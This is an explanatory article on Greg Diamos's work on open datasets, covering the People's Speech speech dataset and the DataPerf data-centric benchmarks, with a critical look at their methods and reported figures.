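# Greg Diamos on data-centric AI, the People's Speech dataset and DataPerf

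## Diamos's argument for open and well-made datasets

Greg Diamos is a computer engineer who has worked on the chips, software and data behind large machine-learning systems. In machine learning, engineers fit a program (the model) to a collection of examples (the dataset) instead of writing its rules by hand. Starting in 2021, Diamos co-wrote a series of papers arguing that a shortage of good, freely available datasets slows the field down, and that making them should become a branch of engineering with its own tools and standards. He also worked on two projects that tried to put this idea into practice. The People's Speech is a large collection of transcribed English speech, and DataPerf is a set of benchmarks (standard tests) for work on data.

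### Career

Diamos earned his doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where he led development of a compiler that let one program run on both ordinary processors and graphics chips. According to the biography on MLCommons' *Datasets Working Group* page, he then designed compiler and chip features at NVIDIA and led research at the Silicon Valley AI Lab of Baidu, the Chinese search company. At Baidu he helped build the speech systems Deep Speech and Deep Voice, and he co-wrote the 2017 study that found a model's error falls predictably as its training data grows.

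Diamos next worked at Landing AI, a startup run by Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks). He led engineers who built visual inspection systems for manufacturers to spot problems such as leaks or surface defects, according to IndustryWeek's *Greg Diamos* profile. While there, he became a founding member of MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics, and chaired its datasets group with Peter Mattson of Google. He then founded Lamini with Sharon Zhou, who had taught computer science at Stanford. Lamini's software let companies adapt language models to their proprietary data. Diamos left in 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, as reported in CRN's *AMD Hires Team Behind Instinct-Boosting AI ISV Lamini*.

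The most recent biography, MWC Barcelona's undated *Greg Diamos*, lists him as a distinguished engineer at the software company RelationalAI and the architect of ScalarLM, an open-source system for training and running language models. He was still speaking as ScalarLM's architect in July 2026, when the cloud company TensorWave advertised a talk by him in *Acceleration Built For Smarter Spend*.

### Data-centric AI

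An engineer can improve a machine-learning system by changing its code or its data. Ng's letter *Data-Centric AI Development* expresses this as the equation "AI system = code + data". Model-centric work looks for a better model while keeping the data fixed, while data-centric work improves the data and keeps the model fixed.

In *Deep learning pioneer Andrew Ng says companies should get 'data-centric'*, Jeremy Kahn (2022) relayed Ng's example of a camera system that checks pills for defects. The people labelling the photographs disagree about how long a scratch must be to count as a defect. A model-centric team would accept their labels and try a larger network, whereas a data-centric team would set a minimum length for a defect, correct the labels to match and retrain the same network. To find such inconsistencies, Ng advises having several people label the same images and seeing where they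 differ. He also recommends studying the trained system's errors and adding examples of the cases it gets wrong, since more examples of what it already handles well help less.

Ng did more than anyone to spread the term, and Kahn called him an evangelist for it, but Ng did not invent the outlook. Hazy Research's *The Road to Software 2.0 or Data‑Centric AI* describes how members of the Stanford research group were complaining around 2016 and 2017 of "new-model-itis", the habit of writing new models to avoid looking hard at the problem and its data. It also names several software companies that shared this view.

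Landing AI sold tools for this kind of work. In November 2021 it raised $57 million, and Ng told Fortune (2021) that the field lacked "a more systematic engineering discipline" for good data. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but his larger claims warrant some caution. He told Kahn that companies with a few dozen or a few hundred well-chosen examples can match systems that internet giants build from billions, but Kahn's article gives no measurement to support this.

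Ng's version also differs from the one Diamos signed. Ng had factories and hospitals in mind, where data are naturally scarce. In the example he gave MIT Sloan, a factory may have made only 50 defective phones, so the 50 photographs of them need to be good. Diamos and his co-authors worried that the world had too few very large datasets that anyone could use. Both Ng and Diamos's group wanted an engineering discipline for data, which is probably why people group them together.

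### "Data Engineering for Everyone"

The fullest statement of the case for open datasets is *Data Engineering for Everyone*, which Vijay Janapa Reddi, Diamos and colleagues published in February 2021. Janapa Reddi, the first author, taught at Harvard, and he and Diamos wrote the paper with Pete Warden and Peter Mattson of Google and David Kanter of MLCommons. They use the term "data engineering" for the work of designing and running the pipelines that produce datasets, and they distinguish it from data science, which draws conclusions from data that someone else has prepared. They never use the phrase "data-centric AI".

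Janapa Reddi and colleagues argue that tools for making datasets should matter about as much as tools for writing code, because data define what a learned program does. In ordinary software the code determines the behaviour, and an operating system such as Linux needs nothing more to run. An image classifier is "a mere curiosity" until someone trains it on examples. They found that machine-learning software was mostly open, shared and well supplied with tools, but people still made datasets slowly and by hand, which they compared to programming before compilers. The big datasets tended to belong to companies with billions of users, and licensing and privacy restrictions kept students and small firms from using them.

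Their model for a solution is open-source software. Programmers once wrote infrastructure code in-house and kept it closed. Shared licences, standards and tools then let large, scattered groups build it together, and the authors wanted the same for data.

They cite as evidence that this is feasible ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images, first released in 2009, that helped set off the deep-learning boom. Researchers at Princeton first tried to gather pictures by hand for each word in a large dictionary, and estimated that they would never finish. They then built a web crawler to find candidate images, a labelling process that handled hundreds of images at once for a few cents, and a learning algorithm that directed the limited human labour to the most promising pictures. Janapa Reddi and colleagues put the cost at under $40,000 for about 10 million images, while the MLCommons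 group that Diamos chaired gives a looser bound of under half a million dollars. Both sums are small relative to ImageNet's influence, but the gap between them is a reason to treat the exact figure with caution.

They then propose to record how real datasets get made, look for techniques that recur, and build systems that automate them. The People's Speech was to be one trial of this approach. Another was "1000 Words in 1000 Languages", a project by Janapa Reddi, Warden and Diamos to produce training data for devices that listen for a spoken command. It relied on forced alignment, which matches a transcript to its audio and gives each word a time stamp. Software can then cut out a clip of every word, which people usually did by ear.

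The analogy with software is useful, but programmers who contribute code know what they are giving away, while a dataset may contain the faces and voices of millions of people who never heard of the project. Janapa Reddi and colleagues partly concede this weakness. They give the example of a photograph whose owner has released it for any use but would still object to its being used to train a face-recognition system for mass surveillance. They also say that nobody has a good way to verify the licences of millions of separate items. They list both as open problems.

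### The survey of industry papers

To show how much open datasets matter, Janapa Reddi and colleagues counted how often the research arms of Facebook, Google and Microsoft used them between 2015 and 2020. They searched each paper for "dataset" or a similar term to learn what data it used, then looked for that dataset online. They counted the paper as using open data only if the dataset had a code repository or its own download page. By this measure, 1,548 of 1,977 papers (78.3%) used open data.

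| Company | Papers included | Number | Using open data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Vision, machine learning, language and speech | 737 | 571 | 77.5% |
| Google | Four major conferences | 605 | 468 | 77.4% |
| Microsoft | Vision and language, from 2017 on | 635 | 509 | 80.2% |

The three companies have remarkably similar shares, even though the selection differed for each. Google's total leaves out 27 papers from 2015 that appear in its yearly figures, but adding them only changes the overall share to 78.4%. The authors also report that the use of open data was rising, but the evidence for this is weaker. Combining the three companies' yearly counts gives a share that stayed between 75% and 78% from 2015 to 2019, then rose to 82% in 2020. Google's share barely changed after 2017, and most of the steady growth was at Microsoft.

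So corporate researchers did rely heavily on datasets that outsiders could download. The authors also wanted the number to support their abstract's claim that open datasets are "the rocket fuel for research and innovation". The survey can't support that claim, for a few reasons.

Published research is a poor guide to which datasets companies use to train their products. Researchers who want to publish have good reason to pick a dataset that reviewers know and rivals can test against, and Janapa Reddi and colleagues themselves list reproducibility and a common basis for comparison among the benefits of open data. A company whose researchers publish results on open datasets may train its products on private data and never write a paper about it.

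The test for openness was also very lenient. A dataset passed if there was somewhere to download it, whatever its licence allowed. Yet MLCommons, on the page of the group that Diamos and Mattson led, says that most public datasets are small, unchanging or "licensed for research use only". Many of the datasets behind the 78.3% may therefore have been legally off limits to a startup building a product, which was the problem the group had set out to fix. The counting rule also does not specify how to treat papers that used both open and private data.

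Wide use shows that open datasets are convenient, perhaps indispensable, for publishing, but it doesn't show that research would have gone more slowly without them. Testing that would require a comparison, say between similar fields that did and did not get a large open dataset. ImageNet is better evidence on this point than the whole survey, but it is a single case, chosen because it succeeded.

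### Joint papers and Diamos's own words

*Data Engineering for Everyone* has five authors and does not attribute parts of its argument to individual authors. It is fair to say Diamos endorsed the argument, and his work at MLCommons suggests he meant it, but no particular sentence is known to be his. Ng's statements are even less direct evidence of Diamos's views. In *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, Ng thanks his team at Landing AI for helping to shape his thoughts on data quality, without naming anyone.

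When Diamos speaks alone, he tends to talk about the quantity of data. In a 2025 talk at a conference on AMD hardware, whose transcript TensorWave posted that April with *ScalarLM* (2025), he said he had long believed that models trained on more data are "going to keep getting smarter". He made a similar point in a 2024 interview. The 2025 talk does not cover data quality or open datasets, but it does cover open software, as he released ScalarLM under a licence that permits any commercial use. He also predicted models that reason about a question first and then train on whether their answer was right. He did not mention that part of the training material would then come from the model rather than from people.

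Diamos may also have argued for better data on his own. AIwire's *Greg Diamos* page lists an article calling for a shift from better models to better data, but the listing does not make clear whether he wrote it or only appears in it.

Diamos's most recent work on open data, again joint, concerns telecoms. In March 2026 the mobile operators' association GSMA (2026) launched Open Telco AI, an initiative to share data, models and computing power for the industry. In August, Tavakkoli, Paulk and colleagues (2026), with Diamos among the twelve authors, described its central resource in *OTel*. Because the strongest general models still struggle with telecoms tasks, they trained existing models further on documented telecoms data, which they released together with separate test sets. This improved all three types of model they tried, and the language models reached 88.2% correct answers. A follow-up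 from October, also titled *OTel* (2026), reports more than 16 million downloads of the models. The approach is close to the one from 2021, but now has the support of a trade association and its corporate partners.

### The blocked release of the Deep Speech data

The stress on licences in Diamos's joint work goes back to an episode at Baidu, which Galvez, Diamos and colleagues (2021) describe in *The People's Speech*, the paper that introduced the dataset. To get Deep Speech started, Baidu had used crowdsourcing platforms to record 12,000 hours of English from 9,600 people reading aloud. In 2018 the company tried to give the recordings away, hoping they would do for speech what ImageNet had done for images. Its lawyers found that the agreement the speakers had accepted covered Baidu's own use but neither public release nor unrestricted commercial use by others. Baidu would have had to ask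 thousands of crowd workers to accept new terms, which was impractical, so it never released the data.

The ten authors cite no document for the legal review and do not say which of them gave the account of it. It may well have been Diamos, who had worked on Deep Speech.

Baidu had paid for the data and wanted to share them, but a form that the speakers had agreed to years earlier prevented this. The case is also relevant to the survey. A leading laboratory had developed a speech system from recordings that no outsider could obtain, and if Baidu had put them online anyway, the survey's rule would have counted them as open. Galvez and colleagues concluded that permission has to come first, so for the People's Speech they gathered only recordings that were in the public domain or already had a licence allowing commercial use.

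## The People's Speech: how the dataset was built and how good it is

The People's Speech holds about 30,000 hours of recorded speech, nearly all of it English, with a transcript for each clip. Engineers use it to train speech recognisers, which turn speech into text. In November 2021, Galvez and colleagues described how they made it, and MLCommons announced its general release that December, as SiliconANGLE (2021) reported. Diamos is the second of the paper's ten authors, but the paper does not list their individual contributions.

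MLCommons needed such a dataset itself. Its speech recognition benchmark relied on LibriSpeech, 1,000 hours of audiobook recordings, while companies trained on larger and more varied data. Such datasets were for sale, but each licence covered a single buyer, so each of the more than 50 member organisations would have had to pay. Free datasets licensed only for research were also unsuitable, because many corporate lawyers regard benchmarking as commercial use.

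### Choosing the recordings

Galvez and colleagues needed suitably licensed recordings that already had transcripts. YouTube has plenty, but its terms of service forbid downloading, and the group's lawyers advised that the ban might apply even to videos whose owners had chosen a permissive licence. Vimeo had only an estimated 1,500 suitable hours. The Internet Archive, a digital library that asks uploaders to state a licence, had 52,500 hours in 76,503 files, so the group used the Archive alone.

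The group kept recordings in the public domain and those under two Creative Commons licences, CC-BY and CC-BY-SA. Both licences allow commercial use with attribution, and CC-BY-SA also requires derived works to carry the same licence. The group left out recordings whose licences forbid derived works, because they thought cutting up a recording and matching it to its transcript creates a derived work. To meet the attribution requirement, they published a file naming the author of each Creative Commons recording. Some users' lawyers were wary of CC-BY-SA, so the recordings under that licence are a separate download.

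Works of the US government made up 28,034 of the source hours, or 53%. The rest included sermons, podcasts, lectures, old radio shows and sports commentary. Galvez and colleagues welcomed background noise because recognisers have to cope with it in use. They estimated from a 5,000-hour sample that the collection contained about 100 hours of bouncing basketballs.

### Matching transcripts to audio

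Most of the transcripts were subtitle files. Subtitles carry times, but these fit the speech only roughly, and a recogniser can train on no more than about 15 seconds of audio at once before the computer runs out of memory. The group therefore had to cut the recordings into short clips and find exactly which words belonged to each. They did this by forced alignment, in three steps:

1. An existing speech recogniser produced a draft transcript, with a time for every word.
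2. Software cut the draft into chunks of about 15 seconds.
3. DSAlign, an open-source alignment program from Mozilla, searched the uploaded transcript for the passage that matched each chunk.

The clip then kept the uploader's words, and the draft was used only to locate the matching passage. If the draft had "suspension claws" where the subtitles had "suspension clause", the surrounding words would still lead to the right passage, and the clip would get the correct spelling.

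Many subtitles did not match the speech at all. Some were translations, some were notes that the speaker had strayed from, and some described the picture. In The Gradient's *New Datasets to Democratize Speech Recognition Technology*, Juan Felipe Cerón, Mark Mazumder and Daniel Galvez, who co-wrote the paper, also describe Mandarin recordings whose "transcripts" had been produced by an English speech recogniser. When DSAlign found no match it could run for hours, so the group stopped it after 200 seconds per recording, and about 10% of the data timed out.

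They then filtered the clips by character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra characters in a transcript divided by the number of characters in the reference transcript. They compared each uploaded transcript with the recogniser's draft and threw the clip away if the rate exceeded 50%. They preferred this to word error rate, the same calculation with words, because the recogniser was bound to miss unfamiliar words, and a misspelt name may be only a letter or two off.

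This left 31,400 hours. The filter removed only 2,050 hours, and the timeouts would account for about 5,000 more. Most of the remaining loss, about 14,000 hours, was presumably silence and audio for which DSAlign found no matching text.

The filter measures how well a transcript agrees with a recogniser's draft, not how accurate it is. A correct transcript of someone with a strong accent can fail because the recogniser got the words wrong. A machine-made transcript will pass if it has the same mistakes as the draft. This second problem probably does occur, since MLCommons' *Dataset Card for People's Speech* reports that some of the training transcripts look like the output of speech recognition systems.

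### Time and cost

DSAlign came with a speech recogniser that ran on ordinary processors and was far too slow for 52,500 hours of audio. Galvez and colleagues write that it needed two hours for each hour of audio, which would have meant 12 years on one machine. The Gradient article reverses the ratio, to one hour for every two hours of audio, which would have meant three years. The team replaced the recogniser with one that ran on graphics chips. Four chips, each able to transcribe 250 hours of audio per hour, finished the job in 52.5 hours. Running DSAlign took roughly another day.

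The group estimated the cost of the alignment at $3,000, or about 6 cents per hour of source audio. They had first estimated that labelling 100,000 hours by hand would cost $5 million, or $50 per hour. At that rate, labelling the 52,500 source hours would have cost about $2.6 million.

Forced alignment does save money, but it needs an existing transcript, which the Archive's uploaders had supplied free, whereas hand-labelling produces one from scratch. The $3,000 also excludes the engineers' time and the earlier runs they made while tuning the system. And the method works only where people have uploaded transcribed speech under suitable licences. In the Archive that meant English, since the next most common language, Malay, had 40 hours.

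### Accuracy of the transcripts

To check the dataset's transcripts, the group had a trained transcriptionist type out 100 randomly chosen clips and compared the two versions. They were identical for 34 clips. Another 22 had a word error rate of up to 8%, which is about the error rate of people transcribing spontaneous speech. The other 44 had between 8% and 35%. Galvez and colleagues concluded that about 10,000 hours had perfect transcripts and about 14,000 hours had worse ones than a person would produce. Many of the errors came from clips that began or ended in the wrong place, so the transcript had a few words too many or too few.

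A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of these shares. With a 95% margin of error, the share of perfect transcripts could be anywhere from 25% to 44%, and the share of poor ones from 35% to 54%, or 11,000 to 17,000 hours. The transcriptionist will also have made some mistakes, which count here as errors in the dataset, and one disputed word in a short clip is enough to cross the 8% threshold.

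### The LibriSpeech test

Galvez and colleagues did not set aside part of the data for testing. The Archive rarely names the speakers, and two people may upload the same recording, so the test voices or even the test clips could also have been in the training data. They instead trained a recogniser on a 20,000-hour subset, in which the transcripts differed from an earlier recogniser's draft by at most 20% of characters, and tested it on LibriSpeech. The new recogniser's word error rate was 9.98% on the clean test and 26.91% on the harder one.

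For comparison, human transcribers get 5.83% of the words wrong on the clean test, and the original version of the same type of model, which was trained on LibriSpeech's own audiobooks, got 1.9% wrong. The People's Speech paper argues that training and test data should resemble each other, and that audiobooks are a poor match for conversation. It concludes from its result only that the dataset contains "a meaningful signal".

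The test supports this modest conclusion, but LibriSpeech's own statistics on which words tend to follow which helped the model choose between possible transcripts. More importantly, the group expected the dataset to be most useful for speech that is not read aloud, and audiobooks cannot test this. They knew of no widely used free test with both conversation and background noise. They also did not train the same model on a different dataset of similar size, so the result does not show whether the People's Speech was a better choice than the alternatives.

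### Conflicting figures

Published descriptions of the dataset differ on several points, including its size. In February 2021, Janapa Reddi, Diamos and colleagues announced a dataset of 87,000 hours of transcribed speech, which they called "100x bigger" than any other public dataset. They had spent less than $20,000 on it. By the end of the year, the dataset had shrunk to about 30,000 hours.

The two totals seem to describe different collections. According to *Prosperity of the Commons*, an article from Landing AI's sister company DeepLearning.AI, the early collection covered 59 languages and included audiobooks. Janapa Reddi and colleagues had also used a text generator to write new sentences and a speech synthesiser to read them. The released version contains only Internet Archive recordings whose transcripts passed alignment. These differences probably explain most of the drop, though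 Galvez and colleagues do not discuss it.

The claim "100x bigger" was wrong even for the larger collection. It is roughly true compared with LibriSpeech's 1,000 hours, but Multilingual LibriSpeech, a larger set of audiobooks released in October 2020, already had 32,000 hours in English, slightly more than the released People's Speech. MLCommons called the dataset only "among the world's largest" in its release announcement, but its datasets group has kept the older claim on its own page, and *Building Data Infrastructure for Low-Resource Languages* (Luger, Mosquera-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) repeated it. It is more accurate to say that, among the datasets that Galvez and colleagues compared, theirs was the only large one with varied speech that companies could use. Multilingual LibriSpeech was all audiobooks, and the 10,000-hour GigaSpeech barred commercial use.

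Galvez and colleagues also report two word error rates on LibriSpeech's clean test, 32.17% in the abstract in the conference proceedings and 9.98% in the full paper. The lower figure is probably the later one, since the Gradient article repeats it. The 9.98% result came from the cleaner 20,000 hours, while the abstract mentions only the full 31,400. The improvement would be a striking success for data-centric AI if the cleaning alone caused it, but nothing published shows that the model and its settings stayed the same.

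The paper gives a cut-off of 50% character error, while the Gradient article gives two stricter ones: transcripts under 20% went into a "clean" subset, those between 20% and 38% went into a "noisy" one, and the rest were discarded.

| Subset | CC-BY and public domain | CC-BY-SA | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17,186 | 2,241 | 19,427 |
| Noisy | 10,515 | 898 | 11,413 |
| Both | 27,701 | 3,139 | 30,840 |

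The release seems to use the stricter rule. Galvez and colleagues describe the download page as having 27,700 hours plus 3,100 hours of CC-BY-SA data, which matches the totals in this table rather than the 31,400 hours from the 50% rule.

### Accents and consent

On the dataset card, MLCommons acknowledges that almost all the speech is in American accents. It also hopes the dataset will help recognisers understand non-native speakers, which seems optimistic given those accents.

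Consent is a harder problem. The People's Speech relies on the licence attached to each recording, which avoids the obstacle that blocked Baidu's release, but the uploader may not be the speaker. Galvez and colleagues accept that even someone who chose an open licence may not have had machine learning in mind, and they worry that others could use the data to clone voices. MLCommons promised to remove recordings on request.

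MLCommons seems less concerned in the dataset card, where it argues that many of the recordings are of legal and government proceedings, so the people involved know that the proceedings are public. But a witness may know that a hearing is public without expecting anyone to train software on the recording. Luger and colleagues, writing for MLCommons in 2025, concede that some contributors may not know they are in its datasets and would not want to be. They call removing voice data "an ongoing challenge".

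### Later versions

Galvez and colleagues described the dataset as "growing", since MLCommons could rerun the software on new uploads. The transcribed part does not appear to have grown, as MLCommons still lists it at just over 30,000 hours. Revisions have instead focused on quality. For version 1.1, MLCommons fixed bugs, moved the data to the hosting site Hugging Face and set a higher standard for the clean subset. The higher standard greatly reduced the clean share, from 63% of the hours at first release to about 23% of the clips now, according to the clip counts on MLCommons' *peoples_speech* page.

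MLCommons has also added validation and test sets, and paid native speakers of American English to transcribe them. Some clips in these sets still have words in the transcript that are missing from the audio, or the reverse, so part of a recogniser's measured error will come from these mismatches.

In late January 2025, according to Kowatek's *MLCommons and Hugging Face team up to release massive speech data set* (2025), MLCommons published a much larger companion dataset, the Unsupervised People's Speech. It has more than a million hours of audio from the Internet Archive, under the same kinds of licence, but no transcripts. It is meant for models that learn the patterns of speech from sound alone and so don't need transcripts, which are scarce in other languages. In *Introducing the Unsupervised People's Speech dataset*, MLCommons' datasets group reports that software detected speech in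 821,412 of those hours and identified 89 languages. The group had not yet removed duplicates. Luger and colleagues give both 821,412 and 736,000 hours of speech in the same paper, without explaining the difference.

MLCommons also says the original dataset influenced Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. It offers no evidence, and OpenAI has not disclosed Whisper's training data.

### Current users and critics

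Researchers still train on the People's Speech, usually alongside other datasets. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Raon-OpenTTS*, included 28,000 hours of it in a 615,000-hour pool for training models that read text aloud. These models imitate the voice in a short sample recording, and the researchers score them partly on how closely they match it. Galvez and colleagues had worried about this use, known as voice cloning, which the licences allow.

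Kim and colleagues also measured the quality of the eleven datasets in their pool. The People's Speech scored lowest for clean sound, partly because its makers wanted noisy recordings. Its transcripts differed from those of a small version of Whisper in 25% of words, compared with 11% for LibriHeavy, a set of audiobooks, and 36% for VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches. Some of these differences will be Whisper's mistakes.

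*FuseAlign* (2026) presents a test for forced-alignment software with 73 clips, 35 of them from the People's Speech. The researchers corrected the transcripts to match exactly what the speakers say. They took only CC-BY recordings and credited the creator of each, which they could do because the People's Speech group had recorded licences and authors.

The sharpest criticism comes from Parcollet, Tseng and colleagues at Samsung (2025), in *Loquacious Set*. They assembled 25,000 hours of English from existing datasets to create a successor to LibriSpeech that companies could use. They judge about 85% of the People's Speech too unreliable for training or testing, because of misaligned clips and wrong or inconsistent transcripts, but do not explain how they arrived at this figure. Even if every clip with any error counts as unreliable, the original quality check gives only 66%, or at most about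 75% after allowing for the small sample.

Parcollet and colleagues nevertheless put 5,900 hours of the People's Speech, about a fifth of the dataset, into their largest training set. They may have taken the current clean subset without its CC-BY-SA recordings. That subset has about 1.5 million training clips, which comes to 5,900 hours at the average clip length that Kim and colleagues measured. Parcollet and colleagues left the People's Speech out of their test data and out of a smaller training set limited to datasets with manually checked transcripts.

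They trained a model of the same size on each training set, which gives some idea of how useful the doubtful data are. The larger set has the same amounts of checked data as the smaller one, plus the 5,900 hours from the People's Speech and 6,100 hours from YODAS, a YouTube dataset with similar faults. The table gives the word error rates.

| Test | Checked data only (13,150 hours) | With People's Speech and YODAS (25,150 hours) |
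|---|---|---|
| Loquacious Set | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| LibriSpeech, harder test | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading aloud) | 16.6% | 14.6% |
| VoxPopuli | 8.2% | 7.6% |

The extra data lowered the error on all four tests, even though its transcripts were worse. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the People's Speech and how much from YODAS, and Parcollet and colleagues had already filtered both. But it is better evidence of the value of the People's Speech than the 2021 test, because it compares models trained with and without the extra data.

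## DataPerf: benchmarks that hold the model fixed and vary the data

DataPerf is a set of public contests in which everyone gets the same model and competes to improve the data, whereas most machine-learning benchmarks fix the dataset and compare models. Parcollet and colleagues applied the same idea when they compared two speech training sets. They trained a model of the same size on each, so that the data would explain the difference in error.

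### The Roman-numeral competition

DataPerf grew out of the Data-Centric AI competition, which Ng's companies Landing AI and DeepLearning.AI ran in 2021. Contestants received 1,500 images of handwritten Roman numerals and a fixed model that had to learn to read them. They could correct labels, remove images and add new ones, up to a limit of 10,000 images, according to *How We Won the First Data-centric AI Competition* by the winning team, GoDataDriven.

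The model was 64.4% accurate with the original images. Ng reported in *Congrats to the Data-Centric Competition Winners!* that 489 individuals and teams submitted 2,458 datasets, the best of which raised accuracy to 86.4%. The paper that introduced DataPerf, by Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues (2022), gives a top score of 85.8% and puts human accuracy at 90.2%. By either figure, the winners closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the original result and human accuracy without changing the model.

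The best entries relied on automated selection and augmentation (adding altered copies of existing images). The organisers had expected contestants to find and fix wrong labels, and some did. Successful teams typically picked some good images, augmented them, trained the model and looked for groups of images that it got wrong in similar ways. This is closer to Ng's advice to study a system's errors than to his pill example, in which the solution was to label consistently.

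The competition doesn't show how much of the gain came from better data rather than more data. A contestant could submit more than six times as many images as the original set contained, and Mazumder and colleagues give no score for a set of 10,000 images collected without special care.

### How DataPerf works

Mazumder and 44 coauthors, including Diamos and Ng, first described DataPerf in 2022 and published the paper in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each task they fix the model's design, its training settings and the scoring rule, so any change in the score must come from the data. Retraining a model for every entry had made the Roman-numeral competition expensive to run, so they chose models that train quickly and let contestants test their ideas on their own computers. MLCommons' online platform, Dynabench, then checks the entries and ranks them on a public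 leaderboard.

Mattson and Paritosh (2023), in *Data-centric ML benchmarking*, announced the first round of challenges in March 2023. They hoped leaderboards would help improve data as they had helped improve models and hardware. Their example was MLPerf, MLCommons' speed benchmark, which they credited with helping to make training over 16 times faster on key tests.

Four of the challenges concern training data: choosing speech clips, choosing images, repairing labels and buying datasets. A fifth, Adversarial Nibbler, collects prompts that look safe but lead image generators to produce unsafe pictures.

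### Choosing speech clips and images

The speech task is to choose clips for training a model that detects particular spoken words, as a phone or smart speaker does. The clips come from the Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus, which covers more than 340,000 words in 50 languages. Software cut the clips out of longer recordings, much as Diamos and his co-authors had planned for "1000 Words in 1000 Languages". Some cuts are wrong, so a clip may contain "weathe-" instead of "weather", or "time to" instead of "time".

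Contestants choose up to 25 or up to 60 clips per language, in English, Portuguese and Indonesian. The model has to learn five words from these clips and recognise when a recording contains something else. It is scored by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of real occurrences it finds.

The paper reports two baselines. One, nested cross-fold selection, tries different subsets and keeps the one that works best on clips held back from training. The other uses software from the company Cleanlab to reject clips whose labels have low probability under a model trained on other clips.

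| Language | Clips chosen | F1 with cross-fold selection | F1 with Cleanlab |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| English | 60 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Portuguese | 25 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Portuguese | 60 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Indonesian | 25 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Indonesian | 60 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

In English, 25 clips chosen by Cleanlab scored 0.49, while 60 chosen by the cross-fold method scored 0.41. Better selection more than made up for having less than half as much data, as supporters of data-centric AI would hope. But Cleanlab's 25 clips scored lower than the cross-fold method's 60 in Portuguese (0.47 against 0.52) and Indonesian (0.37 against 0.42).

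In Indonesian, Cleanlab's advantage was only 0.01 with 25 or 60 clips, whereas going from 25 to 60 added 0.06 with either method. This may be because the Indonesian pool had only 685 clips of the target words to choose from, compared with 3,932 in English. The small advantage is a drawback in a task that the organisers designed with low-resource languages in mind.

In the image task, contestants choose training examples for recognising cupcakes, hawks and sushi from a large pool of photographs. Mazumder and colleagues list three baselines:

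- **Farthest point sampling**, which looks for negative examples that differ as much as possible from one another, had a mean F1 of 0.81.
- **Pseudo-label generation**, which trains several models on part of the data and uses them to label the rest, had 0.79.
- **Modified uncertainty sampling**, which trains a classifier on unreliable labels, uses it to sort the images into positive and negative pools and then picks at random from both, had 0.78.

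Calling these methods baselines is misleading. When MLCommons announced the winners of the 2023 challenges, the same three methods took the first three places in the image task, with matching scores. Cleanlab won the speech task with an average score of 0.468, against 0.422 for the cross-fold method. Jonas Mueller, who led Cleanlab's team, is also a co-author of the DataPerf paper.

The image results compare the best entries with one another, and those entries' scores differ by only 0.03. The results don't include a score for a simple method such as random choice, so readers can't tell from them how much clever selection helped.

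### Repairing labels

In the label-repair task, contestants receive images, some of which have wrong labels. The organisers reversed some labels at random and replaced others with machine-generated ones. The contestant's program ranks the images by its estimate of how much harm each one does. The benchmark then works down the list, correcting any wrong labels and retraining the model after each image. The score is the percentage of images the benchmark has to go through before the model reaches 95% of the accuracy it would have with a fully corrected dataset. A lower score is better.

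Going through the images in random order required checking 51.75% of them, compared with 53.50% in their original order. With a method called DataScope, the share was 15.54%. In a set of 10,000 images, a person would have to check about 1,550 with DataScope, 70% fewer than the 5,175 in random order.

DataScope estimates each image's Shapley value, a concept from game theory that here means the average amount the image adds to the model's accuracy when it joins a subset of the other images. Calculating this exactly would require training on every possible subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra image, so DataScope uses a fast approximation. A team from the company Akridata won the 2023 challenge, lowering the score further to 11.58%. The team also used Shapley values, together with an analysis of the dataset's imbalances and the model's weaknesses, but did not release its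 code.

This is the best evidence in DataPerf that it matters which labels are corrected. The task has a random baseline, the margin is large, and the server reran each submitted program on several hidden tasks. But the 70% is probably optimistic for real work. The benchmark already has the right labels, so every correction is instant and accurate, whereas a human checker is slow and sometimes wrong. Contestants also received a separate set of correctly labelled images, which someone would normally have to produce.

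### Buying data

The last of the four tasks simulates a market for datasets. A buyer with a limited budget sees five examples from each seller, some summary statistics and the prices, then decides how much to buy from each seller. The benchmark trains a classifier on the purchased data and tests it on data the buyer could see before buying.

Mazumder and colleagues ran three baselines in five simulated markets. Buying evenly from every seller gave an average accuracy of 75.1%. Spending the whole budget on one seller gave about 71%, whether the seller was picked at random or fixed in advance.

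Two entries shared first place in 2023. A team from Columbia University reached 76.45% by searching for the single best seller and spending the whole budget there. It searched by making repeated submissions to Dynabench, which the rules allowed, though MLCommons conceded that this was "not a practical approach". A real buyer can't try out every seller's data before paying. Feiyang Kang of Virginia Tech reached 76.17% with a more realistic method, trying to match the purchased data to the data the buyer needed.

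MLCommons describes the Columbia result as 7.92% better than the baseline but doesn't specify the baseline. If the scores are averages over the same five markets, the winner beat the simple rule of buying evenly by only 1.3 percentage points.

### Limits of the design

DataPerf's models are much simpler than the systems most people now associate with AI. The speech task uses two standard kinds of small classifier, and the label-repair task uses decision trees. A large network, trained beforehand on other data, first turns each clip or image into a list of numbers, and the small model learns only from those. This saves a lot of computing, but it means that much of the learning happens before the small model is trained. The results therefore offer little guidance on choosing data to train a large network from scratch.

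Holding the model fixed also makes the results depend on which model the organisers chose. *DataFlex* (2026) compares methods that select or reweight a language model's training data during training. A different method came first on each of two models, beating ordinary training by 5.8 points on Mistral-7B and by 13.4 points on Llama-3.2-3B. So even a fair comparison on one model may pick a method that isn't the best on another.

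Selection methods don't always transfer to other data either. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, tested 11 ways of choosing training images. One of them, EL2N, favours images that are hard for a model early in training. A model trained on the 5% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, that EL2N selected was 15% accurate, while the worst of 30 random selections gave 55.5%. Hard examples tended to be more useful when the methods kept at least half of the data, but the choice of method then made little difference.

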